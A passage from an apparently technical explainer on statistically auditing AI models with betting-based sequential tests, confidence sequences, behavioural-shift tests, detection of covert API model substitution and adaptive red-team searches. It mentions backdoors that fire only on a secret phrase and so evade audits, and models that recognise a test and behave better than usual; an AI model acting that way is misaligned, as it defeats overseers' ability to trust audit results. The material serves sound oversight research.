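| 2 | 8,441 | 0.3% | 6,294 | 1.8% |

Under the betting rule, the auditor needs about 2,557 more clean answers for each failure. The chance of passing shrinks quickly enough with each failure that the total never exceeds 5%, even in an audit with no end date. Under the ordinary bound, the total is already 9.4% after two failures.

In many applications the real error rate of an e-process is well below its limit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that this depends on whether the wealth overshoots the threshold when it first crosses it. In an audit for rare failures the overshoot is tiny, because each clean answer raises the wealth by less than 0.1%. Without a budget limit, the risk of false reassurance in the example is therefore almost exactly 5%.

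Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that Wald's test is anytime-valid if it has no lower boundary and its upper boundary is 1/α. An auditor who kept Wald's approximate value of 16 but ignored the lower boundary would have a 6.25% risk of false reassurance. Without the lower boundary, a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will eventually pass, after an average of about 4,470 answers. But an audit of an unsafe model may never reach a verdict, so the auditor still needs a budget.

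Wald's guarantee also depends on what the auditor tests. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) used his test to stop sampling answers to a question once the leading answer was clear. This rule worked well in practice, but Wald's error guarantee did not hold for it. The paper's alternative runs a separate e-process for each candidate answer.

### The zero-failure rule as a bet

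*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes a standard fixed-size test as a bet too. At the 5% level, a one-unit stake returns 20 units if the data fall in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. The auditor who extended the audit bet one unit on 2,995 clean answers in a row and lost, then bet a second unit on at most one failure in 4,742 answers. Winning 20 units on a total stake of two is only a tenfold return, which corresponds to an error limit of 10%. The actual error rate is 7.6%, below the limit because some runs would win both bets.

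The auditor can also run the zero-failure plan one answer at a time, betting all the wealth that each answer will be clean. A clean answer multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999, the largest fair return, and a failure reduces it to zero. The wealth passes 20 after 2,995 clean answers. During an all-clean run, the auditor can safely check the results after every answer, or pause for a week and resume, because the model can still pass only by producing 2,995 clean answers in a row.

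If the auditor bets all the wealth on seeing no failures, a single failure reduces it to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. It can still be a reasonable choice for an auditor, because it is the quickest way to certify a model that produces no failures, and some harms are serious enough that the auditor would want to stop and investigate after a single case anyway. It is a mistake, however, to continue the test after a failure as if some wealth remained.

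An auditor who keeps some wealth in reserve can also change plans. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), a tester doesn't need a complete strategy, as long as each bet is made before the next look at the data and risks only the capital left from earlier bets. The auditor could therefore bet more cautiously after a failure, or hand the audit and its remaining wealth to another team.

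Each new bet must still be fair under the original null hypothesis. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing the later experiment. If an auditor switches to easier prompts halfway through, the model may fail less often on them even though its failure rate on the original prompts is above the threshold. The bets are then no longer fair, and the final wealth is not reliable evidence about the original claim.

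### Choosing what to bet on

The error guarantee holds whatever acceptable rate the auditor chooses for the bet, but that choice determines how quickly a safe model passes. In the example, one failure cancels the gains from 2,557 clean answers, so the wealth tends to grow only if the model gives more than 2,557 clean answers per failure. A model that fails once in 2,000 answers fails half as often as the threshold allows, but the auditor will usually lose money betting on it and may never certify it.

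The auditor can hedge by splitting the stake, which is called the method of mixtures. If the auditor bets half the initial unit on a rate of 1 in 10,000 and half on 1 in 2,000, the total wealth is still an e-process, because the average of two fair bets is fair. An all-clean run now needs 3,884 answers to reach a wealth of 20, up from 3,327, but a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 will eventually pass, after about 24,000 answers on average. Ramdas and colleagues also describe a plug-in method, in which the auditor bets on a rate estimated from the answers so far. The auditor has to smooth this estimate so that a clean start does not lead to staking everything on the next answer.

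Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated medical trials to measure how much the size of the bet matters. In these trials, 30% of patients responded to the control treatment and 45% to the new one, with up to 200 patients in each group. Betting 31% of current wealth on each pair of patients worked best and detected the difference in 72% of trials. Betting 10% detected it in 12% of trials, and betting 50% detected it in 59%. A poorly sized bet wastes data but does not make the test invalid, and false positives stayed below the 2.5% target in every case.

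### Confidence sequences

The auditor may want a bound on the failure rate as well as a verdict on one threshold. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated confidence.

To build one, the auditor runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate p. If each bet is on a rate ten times lower than p, the wealth after k failures in n answers is

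W(p) = 10^(−k) × [(1 − p/10)/(1 − p)]^(n − k).

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this wealth equals 20. The bet against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate stays below every bound in the sequence. For 300 answers, the bounds compare as follows:

| Failures in 300 answers | Fixed-size bound | Confidence-sequence bound |
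|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 1.10% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 1.95% |
| 2 | 2.08% | 2.79% |
| 3 | 2.56% | 3.63% |

The bound is 11% higher than the fixed-size bound after a clean run and 42% higher after three failures, because this bet suits models that rarely fail. If the auditor instead hedges over all possible failure rates by spreading the stake according to the Jeffreys prior, the upper bound after 300 clean answers rises to 2.12%. That method also produces lower bounds once failures appear, so it should be compared with the two-sided fixed-size bound, which is 1.22%.

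Because all the bounds hold simultaneously, the auditor may keep the lowest one reached so far. After 299 clean answers, the tenfold bet gives a bound of 1.11%. If the next answer fails, the formula gives 1.95%, but the earlier bound remains valid. Reporting both is still useful because a sudden cluster of failures could mean that the model or the grader has changed, in which case neither bound can be trusted.

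*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses a one-sided confidence sequence to audit how well models handle reworded questions. The auditor sets the confidence level and the maximum number of paraphrases beforehand, then tests the model on fresh paraphrases from one generator and may stop once the bound is good enough. The guarantee covers only paraphrases from that generator.

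### Group-sequential designs

Medical trials usually handle early stopping with a group-sequential design instead. The investigators choose a small number of interim looks in advance and make the stopping criterion at each look strict enough to keep the total error rate within its limit.

The same approach can fix the extended audit. Suppose the auditor plans to certify the model after 3,700 answers with no failures, after 5,600 with at most one, or after 7,200 with at most two. A model that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes this audit 4.9% of the time, and one that fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 97% of the time. With the same maximum of 7,200 answers, the e-process that bets on 1 in 10,000 certifies the second model only 90% of the time, because part of its permitted error is reserved for an audit that might continue.

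Sokolova and Sokolov found a larger gap in their simulated trials. With 20 evenly spaced looks, a group-sequential test detected the better treatment 86.1% of the time and the e-process 72.3%. The e-process's false-positive rate was only 1.2% by the end of the trials, against a target of 2.5%. Applying an ordinary test at every look produced false positives in 14.8% of trials. Across other response rates and treatment effects, the group-sequential test's advantage ranged from about 2 percentage points for large effects to 28 for small ones.

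They also report that the advantage reverses when investigators check after every pair of patients, and the group-sequential test's power falls to 10%. That result is doubtful because the group-sequential boundary in that simulation missed its target, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and because Sokolova and Sokolov tried only one shape of boundary. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) suggests that the shape matters. In its simulations, e-processes tended to do better than the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which makes early stopping difficult, and came very close to the Pocock boundary, which makes it easier.

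Auditors who know their maximum budget can commit to a maximum sample size in advance. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that this permits a threshold below 1/α, while still allowing them to stop before reaching the maximum. With a cap of 6,000 answers, the threshold in the running example falls from 20 to about 18.1, and a clean run needs 3,217 answers instead of 3,327. Testing beyond the cap could break the guarantee.

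Brannath and Fischer prove that flexible trial designs and e-processes can each be rewritten as the other, but in practice they differ in how they use the permitted error. Trial designs are meant to use all of it by the planned end, so a trial that ends without rejecting the null hypothesis has none left for further testing. If an e-process stops at a wealth of 8, the model is not certified, but another auditor can start from 8 and needs only to multiply it by 2.5 to reach the threshold of 20.

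For a single pre-release audit with a firm budget and a few scheduled reviews, a group-sequential design will usually certify more of the safe models than an e-process. An e-process is better when nobody can say how often people will look at the results or when testing will end, as is common when several teams test the same model in turn or an auditor continues to sample a model's answers after release.

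## Detecting a small change in behaviour: comparing two versions of a model

Suppose that a model fails in 1% of its answers and that an update raises the rate to 1.5%. An auditor who compares equal samples from the two versions needs about 7,700 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual formula for the number of answers per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

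where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. The cost grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples it. A rise from 1% to 1.25% takes about 28,000 answers per version. Small shifts in common behaviours are expensive too: detecting the rise in poor medical advice from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 per version.

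To use this formula, the auditor must guess the size of the shift in advance. Nobody knows that size after an update, and a large shift would show up long before the planned sample was complete. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a sequential test that compares two versions of a model one prompt at a time.

### How the test works

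The auditor needs API access to both versions and a scoring function that rates each answer from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity classifier. In the strictest form of the test, the null hypothesis is that the two versions' scores have the same distribution. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Both versions answer a new prompt, and the scoring function gives the old version's answer a score b and the new version's a score b′.
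2. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training data are the scores from earlier prompts.
3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level, the auditor stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains again on all the scores so far.

If nothing has changed and the network has not yet been trained on the current scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same expected value. The expected multiplier is then 1, so the wealth is an e-process. The guarantee holds even though both versions answer the same prompt, because correlation between the scores does not affect the expected difference.

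The network learns which scores have become more common, so the test can detect a change that leaves the average score the same, such as an increase in both very toxic and harmless answers.

With a yes/no score, only the failure rate can change. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the best fixed bet gains 20% of the current wealth when only the new version fails and loses 20% when only the old one does. If the two versions fail independently, the wealth takes about 6,000 prompts on average to reach 20, and a real network would first have to learn this bet. The sequential test therefore saves few prompts when the shift is small, but it stops much sooner when the shift is large.

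### Tolerating a small change

Almost any update changes the distribution of scores slightly, so an auditor may want to ignore shifts below some size, ε. Richter and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind could achieve. The null hypothesis becomes that this distance is at most ε, and the multiplier becomes

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

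Under the null hypothesis, the numerator has an expected value of at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) = 1 + ε + ε²/2 + … is at least 1 + ε, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

Dividing by 1 + ε would preserve the guarantee and reduce the wealth less. The difference is negligible for ε = 0.0038, the strictest tolerance Richter and colleagues used. For their largest toxicity tolerance, 0.076, dividing by 1 + ε would leave about sixteen times as much wealth after 1,000 prompts.

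### Corrupted models and false alarms

In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, by training each on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during this training and compared every checkpoint with its original on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They used Google's Perspective API to score toxicity and set the test's tolerance to zero. Each comparison used up to 2,000 prompts and ran 48 times. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away.

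Richter and colleagues measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself under a different random seed, in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. Their 2024 preprint reports a false-alarm rate below 4%, while the published version reports a rate below 5%. A table in the published version lists 4.2% for Llama 3, which is one run in 24, and zero for the other two models. One false alarm in 24 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 18%, so the assurance that the rate is below 5% comes from the proof rather than the experiment.

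No such proof exists for an ordinary test repeated after every observation. *Who Drifted* (2026), which examines whether an apparent change comes from a model or its grader, reports that a standard z-test used this way raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed.

### Unrelated training and translation

The second experiment simulated an outside audit of whether harmless-looking training had made a model more toxic. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks, such as mathematics with grammatical tagging, and toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic variant, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a publicly available Llama 3 model tuned to refuse less.

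With ε = 0.0038, the test detected all five variants in every run. It detected each variant less often as ε approached that variant's estimated distance from the original, and detections stopped at high tolerances. For one variant, the test raised three false alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerances that should have covered the change. Richter and colleagues calculate an 8.6% probability of this happening by chance, which is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a 5% error rate. The probability of three or more is 12%. Chance is a plausible explanation at either figure, but the estimated distance may also have been too low.

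The translation audit finished much faster. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. They compared Llama 3 with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and the test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. The change was large, however. The average translation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.168 for Llama 3 and 0.297 for Aya, partly because Llama 3 sometimes misread the instructions or added unnecessary English text.

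Repeating the comparison with larger models showed no difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples, although the average score rose from 0.079 to 0.123. The tolerance had risen to 0.0604 because worked examples helped the larger Llama 3 much more. An improvement of more than half counted as acceptable because a change of prompt could produce one nearly as large.

### What a tolerance of 0.0038 hides

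For the toxicity audit, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling parameters. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, lowered the nucleus-sampling cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 and raised the maximum length from 100 to 250 tokens. This choice of ε assumes that a change no larger than one caused by ordinary settings is unimportant. But changing the settings can make a model more harmful, and nobody showed that this change was harmless. The three adjustments may also partly cancel out, since a higher temperature makes answers more varied and a lower cut-off makes them less so.

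The figure also depends on how much data the network receives. In a case study, the estimated distances for two of the corrupted checkpoints were still rising when the network had used the entire dataset. Richter and colleagues based ε on smaller training sets to match what the network can learn during an audit. ε is therefore a setting for one test, not a general measure of how much a model has changed.

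For a yes/no failure, the distance is never larger than the change in the failure rate, so any change of up to 0.38 percentage points is within the tolerance. A harm could rise from 0.1% to 0.48% of answers, becoming almost five times as common, and the null hypothesis would still be true.

The test can miss even larger changes. Wealth grows in the long run only if the average logarithm of the multiplier, before the division, exceeds ε. A distance above ε does not guarantee that some bet achieves this, because the average logarithm is always smaller than the average gain. Richter and colleagues incorrectly argue in an appendix that it does. For independent failures rising from 1% to 1.5%, the best bet has an average logarithm of about 0.0005, and the division subtracts 0.0038. The wealth shrinks however many prompts the auditor uses, and would grow only if the new failure rate exceeded about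 2.6%.

An auditor of yes/no failures can avoid this problem by subtracting the tolerated rise, δ, inside the bet and multiplying the wealth by

1 + λ(b′ − b − δ),

where λ is the size of the bet. The expected multiplier is at most 1 when the true rise is δ or less, and a small enough λ makes the wealth grow whenever the rise is larger. The cost remains high: with a tolerated rise of 0.38 points, detecting a rise of 0.5 points from a 1% base takes about 100,000 prompts.

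If the test detects no difference, the auditor still cannot conclude that the two versions behave alike. That conclusion requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some margin. If both versions fail in 1% of answers, the auditor needs about 4,900 answers from each for an 80% chance of showing that the rate has risen by less than 0.5 percentage points. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests, including sequential ones, in which the margin may depend on the data. Such tests could help an auditor who has no reason to choose a particular margin in advance.

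### Changes confined to rare inputs

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Suppose an update makes a model that never failed before fail on one prompt in 10,000. An audit of 4,000 prompts has only a 33% chance of including any affected prompts. Even if it includes one, that single failure cannot trigger an alarm from the starting wealth, because each prompt can at most double the wealth. Reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes at least five such failures, or about 50,000 prompts on average, even with no tolerance and the largest possible bets.

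### Noticing that an API serves a different model

Someone who uses a model through an API may first want to know whether it is still the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that providers could covertly substitute another model to cut costs or relieve an overloaded server. A model's behaviour can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

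Detecting any change between two versions of a model is often easier than detecting a change in a harmful behaviour, because the auditor can choose whichever prompts best distinguish the versions. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which the two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie and visibly shift the mix of answers. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the returned text.

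Some APIs also return the log probabilities of likely tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and compared the log probabilities of the reply's first token over time. This was sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers. An alarm from such a test is a cheap signal that a behavioural audit is due, but it doesn't show whether the new model is more harmful.

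These methods can also be too sensitive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that offered nominally the same model, and their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in numerical precision and software. To address this problem, the auditor in *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. The auditor then sets the alarm threshold high enough to keep false alarms at about 5% or less under every configuration. This tolerates the kinds of change that honest providers make, whereas a single tolerance like ε permits any change below a certain size, including a harmful one.

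*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. With 200 requests, its power to detect a provider that diverted 10% of requests to another model ranged from 33% to 100% for the main substitutes. For one deployment of an older Qwen model, however, its power was zero, and rose to only 7% when the provider diverted 25% of requests. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

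Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) also audit partial diversion in *SLICE*. They simulated an API that advertises an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but sends some requests to a 1.7-billion-parameter version. Following Zhang and colleagues, they asked for random output, because language models are poor random number generators and different models are biased in different ways. When asked for eight random digits, the larger model replied "73951842" 29% of the time, and the smaller one replied with the ten digits "0123456789" 95% of the time.

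The method produces a confidence sequence for the fraction of diverted requests without a formula for the probability of each reply. For each candidate fraction, the auditor mixes stored replies from the two models in that proportion and draws ten for comparison. A scoring function, fixed before the new reply arrives, rates all eleven replies. The auditor then multiplies the wealth staked against that candidate by the new reply's score divided by the average score of the eleven. If the candidate is correct, the new reply is another draw from the same mixture, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1, however poor the scoring function is. The auditor excludes a candidate once the wealth staked against it reaches 10, which gives 90% confidence.

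When the API diverted 10% of requests, this method ruled out honest service after a median of 16 queries, compared with 73 for a simpler betting method. With 30% diverted, it took 5 queries instead of 21. Cortinovis and colleagues also recomputed an ordinary 90% confidence interval after every reply. The interval excluded the true fraction at some point in up to 70% of runs, while their own confidence sequence did so in at most 9%.

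The detection times are short because the two models' replies barely overlap. At 10% diversion, the median wait for the first diverted reply is seven queries, and a version of the method given the true fraction needed only seven. The replies came from real models, but Cortinovis and colleagues controlled the diversion and knew both models. They note that their scores would have little power if the API used a third model.

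## Choosing the next test from the last result: an adaptive audit

Most of the audits described so far draw their prompts from a distribution that the auditor fixes in advance. People looking for a model's weak spots usually choose each prompt after reading the answer to the last one. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that developers often search this way with only 10 to 50 test cases, because labelling answers is slow and expensive. They propose two sequential tests for such searches, one that can show that the model has a weak spot and another that can show that it has passed this particular search.

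### Why a search cannot estimate an average

Suppose 5% of users' prompts concern a topic on which a model fails 10% of the time, and the model fails on 0.1% of all other prompts. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. An auditor who discovers the topic and spends 90% of the remaining tests on it will see failures in about 9% of those tests, fifteen times the overall rate. An auditor who never found the topic would report a rate close to 0.1%.

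Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how much such figures depend on the auditor in *CART*, an automated system in which one model writes the tests, another grades the answers, and each result guides the next test. They kept the audited model fixed and tried all 49 pairings of seven models as test-writer and grader. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%, while a fixed set of prompts gave 0% to 5.5%, depending on the grader. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the rate was 9.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tests and 77% when GPT-5.5 did. They warn that these rates describe the results of each search, not how often the model fails in deployment.

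An auditor can recover an average from adaptively chosen tests if the probability of each choice is known. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) choose informative items from a fixed pool, then correct the resulting bias by giving less weight to items they were more likely to choose early on. *CELEUS* (2026) extends this idea to confidence sequences and reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labels than competing methods. It requires a fixed pool and a minimum selection probability for every remaining item. An auditor who invents a new prompt after reading the last answer has neither, and so cannot reweight the results.

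### The two null hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether a weak group of inputs exists, which does not require an average. A group is any set of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of the distribution (5% in their experiments), and it is weak if the model's failure rate on it exceeds a tolerated rate. The null hypothesis is that the model has no weak groups.

This hypothesis can distinguish between models with the same overall failure rate. For example, the earlier Model A fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in a thousand. If the tolerated rate is 1%, Model A has no weak groups, but Model B has one because a group that contains all of its bad prompts and makes up 5% of the distribution has a failure rate of 2%.

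The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will succeed: by answer m at the latest, it will be choosing weak groups, and it will choose only weak groups from then on. The number m is the budget for the search. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the model has passed the audit. Three situations are possible:

| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|
| No weak group exists | True | False |
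| A weak group exists and the search settles on weak groups by answer m | False | True |
| A weak group exists but the search does not settle on weak groups by answer m | False | False |

Running two tests at the 5% level normally allows up to a 10% risk of at least one false rejection, so statisticians make each test stricter. Here the two null hypotheses are never both true, so at most one can be falsely rejected, and the total risk stays at 5% without correction.

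In the third situation, however, both null hypotheses are false, so either verdict is formally correct. A model with a serious weakness can therefore pass the audit without any error in the test.

### Betting on a weak group

Before each answer, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random prompt from it and bets that the model fails on this group more often than the tolerated rate. The wealth is a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test, but failures raise it and clean answers lower it. If no group is weak, meaning none exceeds the tolerated rate, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average, whichever group the auditor picks. The wealth is therefore an e-process, even though every choice depends on the earlier answers. The auditor reports a weak group when the wealth reaches 20.

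Suppose the tolerated rate is 0.1% and the auditor bets on 10%. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 100, and each clean answer multiplies it by 0.901. One failure is enough to reject the model's null if it follows at most 15 clean answers, because 100 × 0.901¹⁵ is about 21, just above the threshold of 20. Two failures are enough with at most 59 clean answers, and three with at most 103. If the model fails at exactly 0.1% in every group, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.7%, well below the 5% limit, because a failure usually raises the wealth far above 20. Since one failure can decide the audit, the auditor should check its label by hand.

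A group with a true failure rate of 10% has an 81% chance of producing a failure in its first 16 answers. With the same bet, the auditor's wealth tends to grow only if the group's failure rate is above about 2.2%, so an auditor testing a group that fails 1% of the time, ten times the tolerated rate, will probably lose the stake. One remedy is to estimate the failure rate from the answers so far and bet on that estimate.

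### Allowing for a learning period

An auditor who starts without knowing which group is weak will lose wealth while looking for it. In the example, 39 clean answers reduce the wealth to 0.017, and a failure on the next answer raises it only to 1.7.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by splitting the initial stake among bets that start at different times, a technique they adapt from methods for detecting changes in a data stream. Suppose the auditor puts one-fortieth of the stake on a bet starting at each of the first 40 answers. Late bets have lost little by the time the search succeeds. After 39 clean answers, a failure on the fortieth now brings the total wealth to 24.8, which is enough to reject.

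The split works less well when the auditor finds the weakness immediately. A failure on the very first answer gives the single bet a wealth of 100 but the split bet only 2.5, because only one-fortieth of the stake is in play. With the split, a first failure rejects the null on its own only if it comes between the 16th and 42nd answers. *E-detectors* (2022), which develops the general theory of such combined bets, describes a similar drawback, which is that the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time when the change occurs.

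### Why a pass must wait for the budget

The auditor's null allows the search to succeed as late as answer m. Until then, a search that is about to find a weak group can look exactly like one that never will, and a test would declare a pass equally often in both cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test at the 5% level can have more than a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass before answer m.

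From answer m on, the auditor can bet the other way, that the failure rate is below the tolerated rate. At a tolerated rate of 0.1%, a pass takes at least 2,995 clean answers counted from answer m, the same number as in the zero-failure plan. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass comes at answer 3,034, although the same audit could find a weak group with a single answer.

A pass shows only that at least one of the groups chosen from answer m on is not weak, because the null hypothesis being rejected is that all of them are. An auditor who wants a stronger result can stop switching groups at answer m and draw every later prompt from the most suspicious group. The 2,995 clean answers would then show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that group is below 0.1%.

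To conclude that the model has no weak groups, the auditor must also assume what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency. This means that if a weak group exists, the failure rates of the groups the search chooses eventually settle above the tolerated rate. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such a search, the third situation in the table disappears as the budget grows without limit, so passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no weak groups. A search can meet this condition by sampling at random, training a separate model to predict where failures occur, and testing where it predicts the most failures.

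The theorem does not specify how large a budget a search needs to be reliable. Zhou and colleagues suggest basing m on practical considerations, such as how many prompts a typical user might try when testing an application, and choosing a larger m when the stakes are high or the weak group may be small. A search that never stops exploring can also violate the condition, because it will keep choosing some groups where the model performs well.

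### Simulated defects in science questions

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated the results instead of using a language model, assigning each combination of subject and education level a probability of a correct answer. The tolerated error rate was 15%. They created one sound model and three with a defect in chemistry, where accuracy was 25% to 40% for the large defect, 50% to 75% for the medium one and 60% to 77% for the small one. Each audit had a budget of 40 and could use up to 250 answers. They repeated every audit 100 times.

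The adaptive auditor converted the text of each question into a numerical representation, without being given the question's subject. After every answer, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict which questions the model would get wrong. It then concentrated on the questions with the worst predicted performance, or explored further if no group looked weak.

This auditor found the defects much more often than two auditors with fixed plans, one of which sampled evenly across the subjects and levels. The bet that combined a learning period with an estimated failure rate worked best of the four kinds. An auditor who knew the defect in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 answers, so most of the answers in an adaptive audit go towards finding the weak group.

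The auditors with fixed plans often passed the defective models. Those verdicts were formally correct, since the searches had not found the defect, but a reader would probably take them as evidence that the models were sound. When the model was sound, the better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept finding the groups where it did worst.

The large defect would have been easy to find without a sophisticated search. Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, so even with perfect scores in biology and physics, the model's overall accuracy could not have exceeded 75%, well below the required 85%. The test for false alarms was also easy to pass. No method reported a defect in the sound model, but that model's accuracy in chemistry was 92% to 96%, far above the threshold. The proof is better evidence than this experiment that false alarms stay below 5%.

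### An audit of clinical notes

The second experiment used real errors from a hospital pipeline, in which a language model extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's output matched the experts' labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Zhou and colleagues set the required accuracy at 83% and ran each audit 40 times, with up to 400 answers.

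The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the most errors, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The same kind of bet again had the most power and needed the fewest answers, except against an auditor who already knew of a poorly performing category.

Weak spots were again common, with 11 of the 28 categories below 83%. The definition of a group made the outcome even less surprising. Each comparison in the stored data is either right or wrong, so the 12% that are wrong form a group larger than 5%, on which the pipeline's accuracy is zero. Even a pipeline that was right in 99% of the comparisons would have a weak group, because the 1% that are wrong, combined with enough correct ones to make up 5%, would have an accuracy of 80%.

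The model's null is therefore false for almost any system that makes a noticeable number of errors on fixed inputs. Rejecting it is still informative, because the auditor must choose a group before seeing the answer, so the wealth is likely to reach 20 only if the auditor can tell in advance where errors are common. The experiment shows that errors in this pipeline are predictable from the text, which is more useful to its developers than knowing that some set of errors exists.

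### Smaller gaps and rarer failures

The quick verdicts in these experiments depended on large gaps in accuracy. When the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor already knows which group is weak, even the best fixed bet needs more than 40 answers on average to reject the model's null if the group's accuracy is 70%, and more than 330 if it is 80%. Passing was quick because the tolerated error rate was high. At a rate of 15%, as few as 19 correct answers from answer m on can be enough, compared with 2,995 at 0.1%.

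Searching for groups of at least 5% gives limited help when failures are rare. If all of a model's failures fall within such a group, its failure rate there is at most twenty times the overall rate. A model that fails once in a million answers would fail once in 50,000 within the group, so even an auditor who knew the group in advance would need about 50,000 answers, on average, to see one failure. Small differences also take many answers to detect. To show that a known group fails 0.2% of the time when the tolerated rate is 0.1%, the auditor needs more than 7,700 answers on average.

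The betting formula doesn't include the 5% minimum, so the auditor can lower it. This would help most with a backdoor. Even if only one prompt in 100,000 contains the secret phrase, an auditor who guesses the phrase can trigger the failure on the first attempt. But there are vastly more possible groups when the groups are smaller, and the auditor will pass the model if the search never includes the phrase.

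The auditor must also draw prompts at random from the chosen group. If the auditor picks the most suspicious prompt instead, a failure on it does not show that the whole group is weak. When auditors write their own prompts, or have a language model write them, the results apply to the distribution of generated prompts, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A weak group found this way may be much rarer among real users than the audit assumed, and a pass covers only the kinds of prompt in that distribution.

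### The strength of the auditor

A pass means little if the search was weak, whatever the tolerated rate. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures, as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". Zhou and colleagues apply this warning to broad claims of robustness based on weak auditors.

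An auditor can measure a search's strength by running it on models with known defects, as the GPQA experiment did. If the search misses most of the defective models, finding nothing in a new model provides little reassurance. The auditor should also run it on models known to be sound because, as Kaur argues, a failed search is evidence of safety only if the search can distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. Kaur adds that developers routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for comparison but almost never report how often their searches succeed on those models. That success rate may also overstate the search's strength if the model under audit recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

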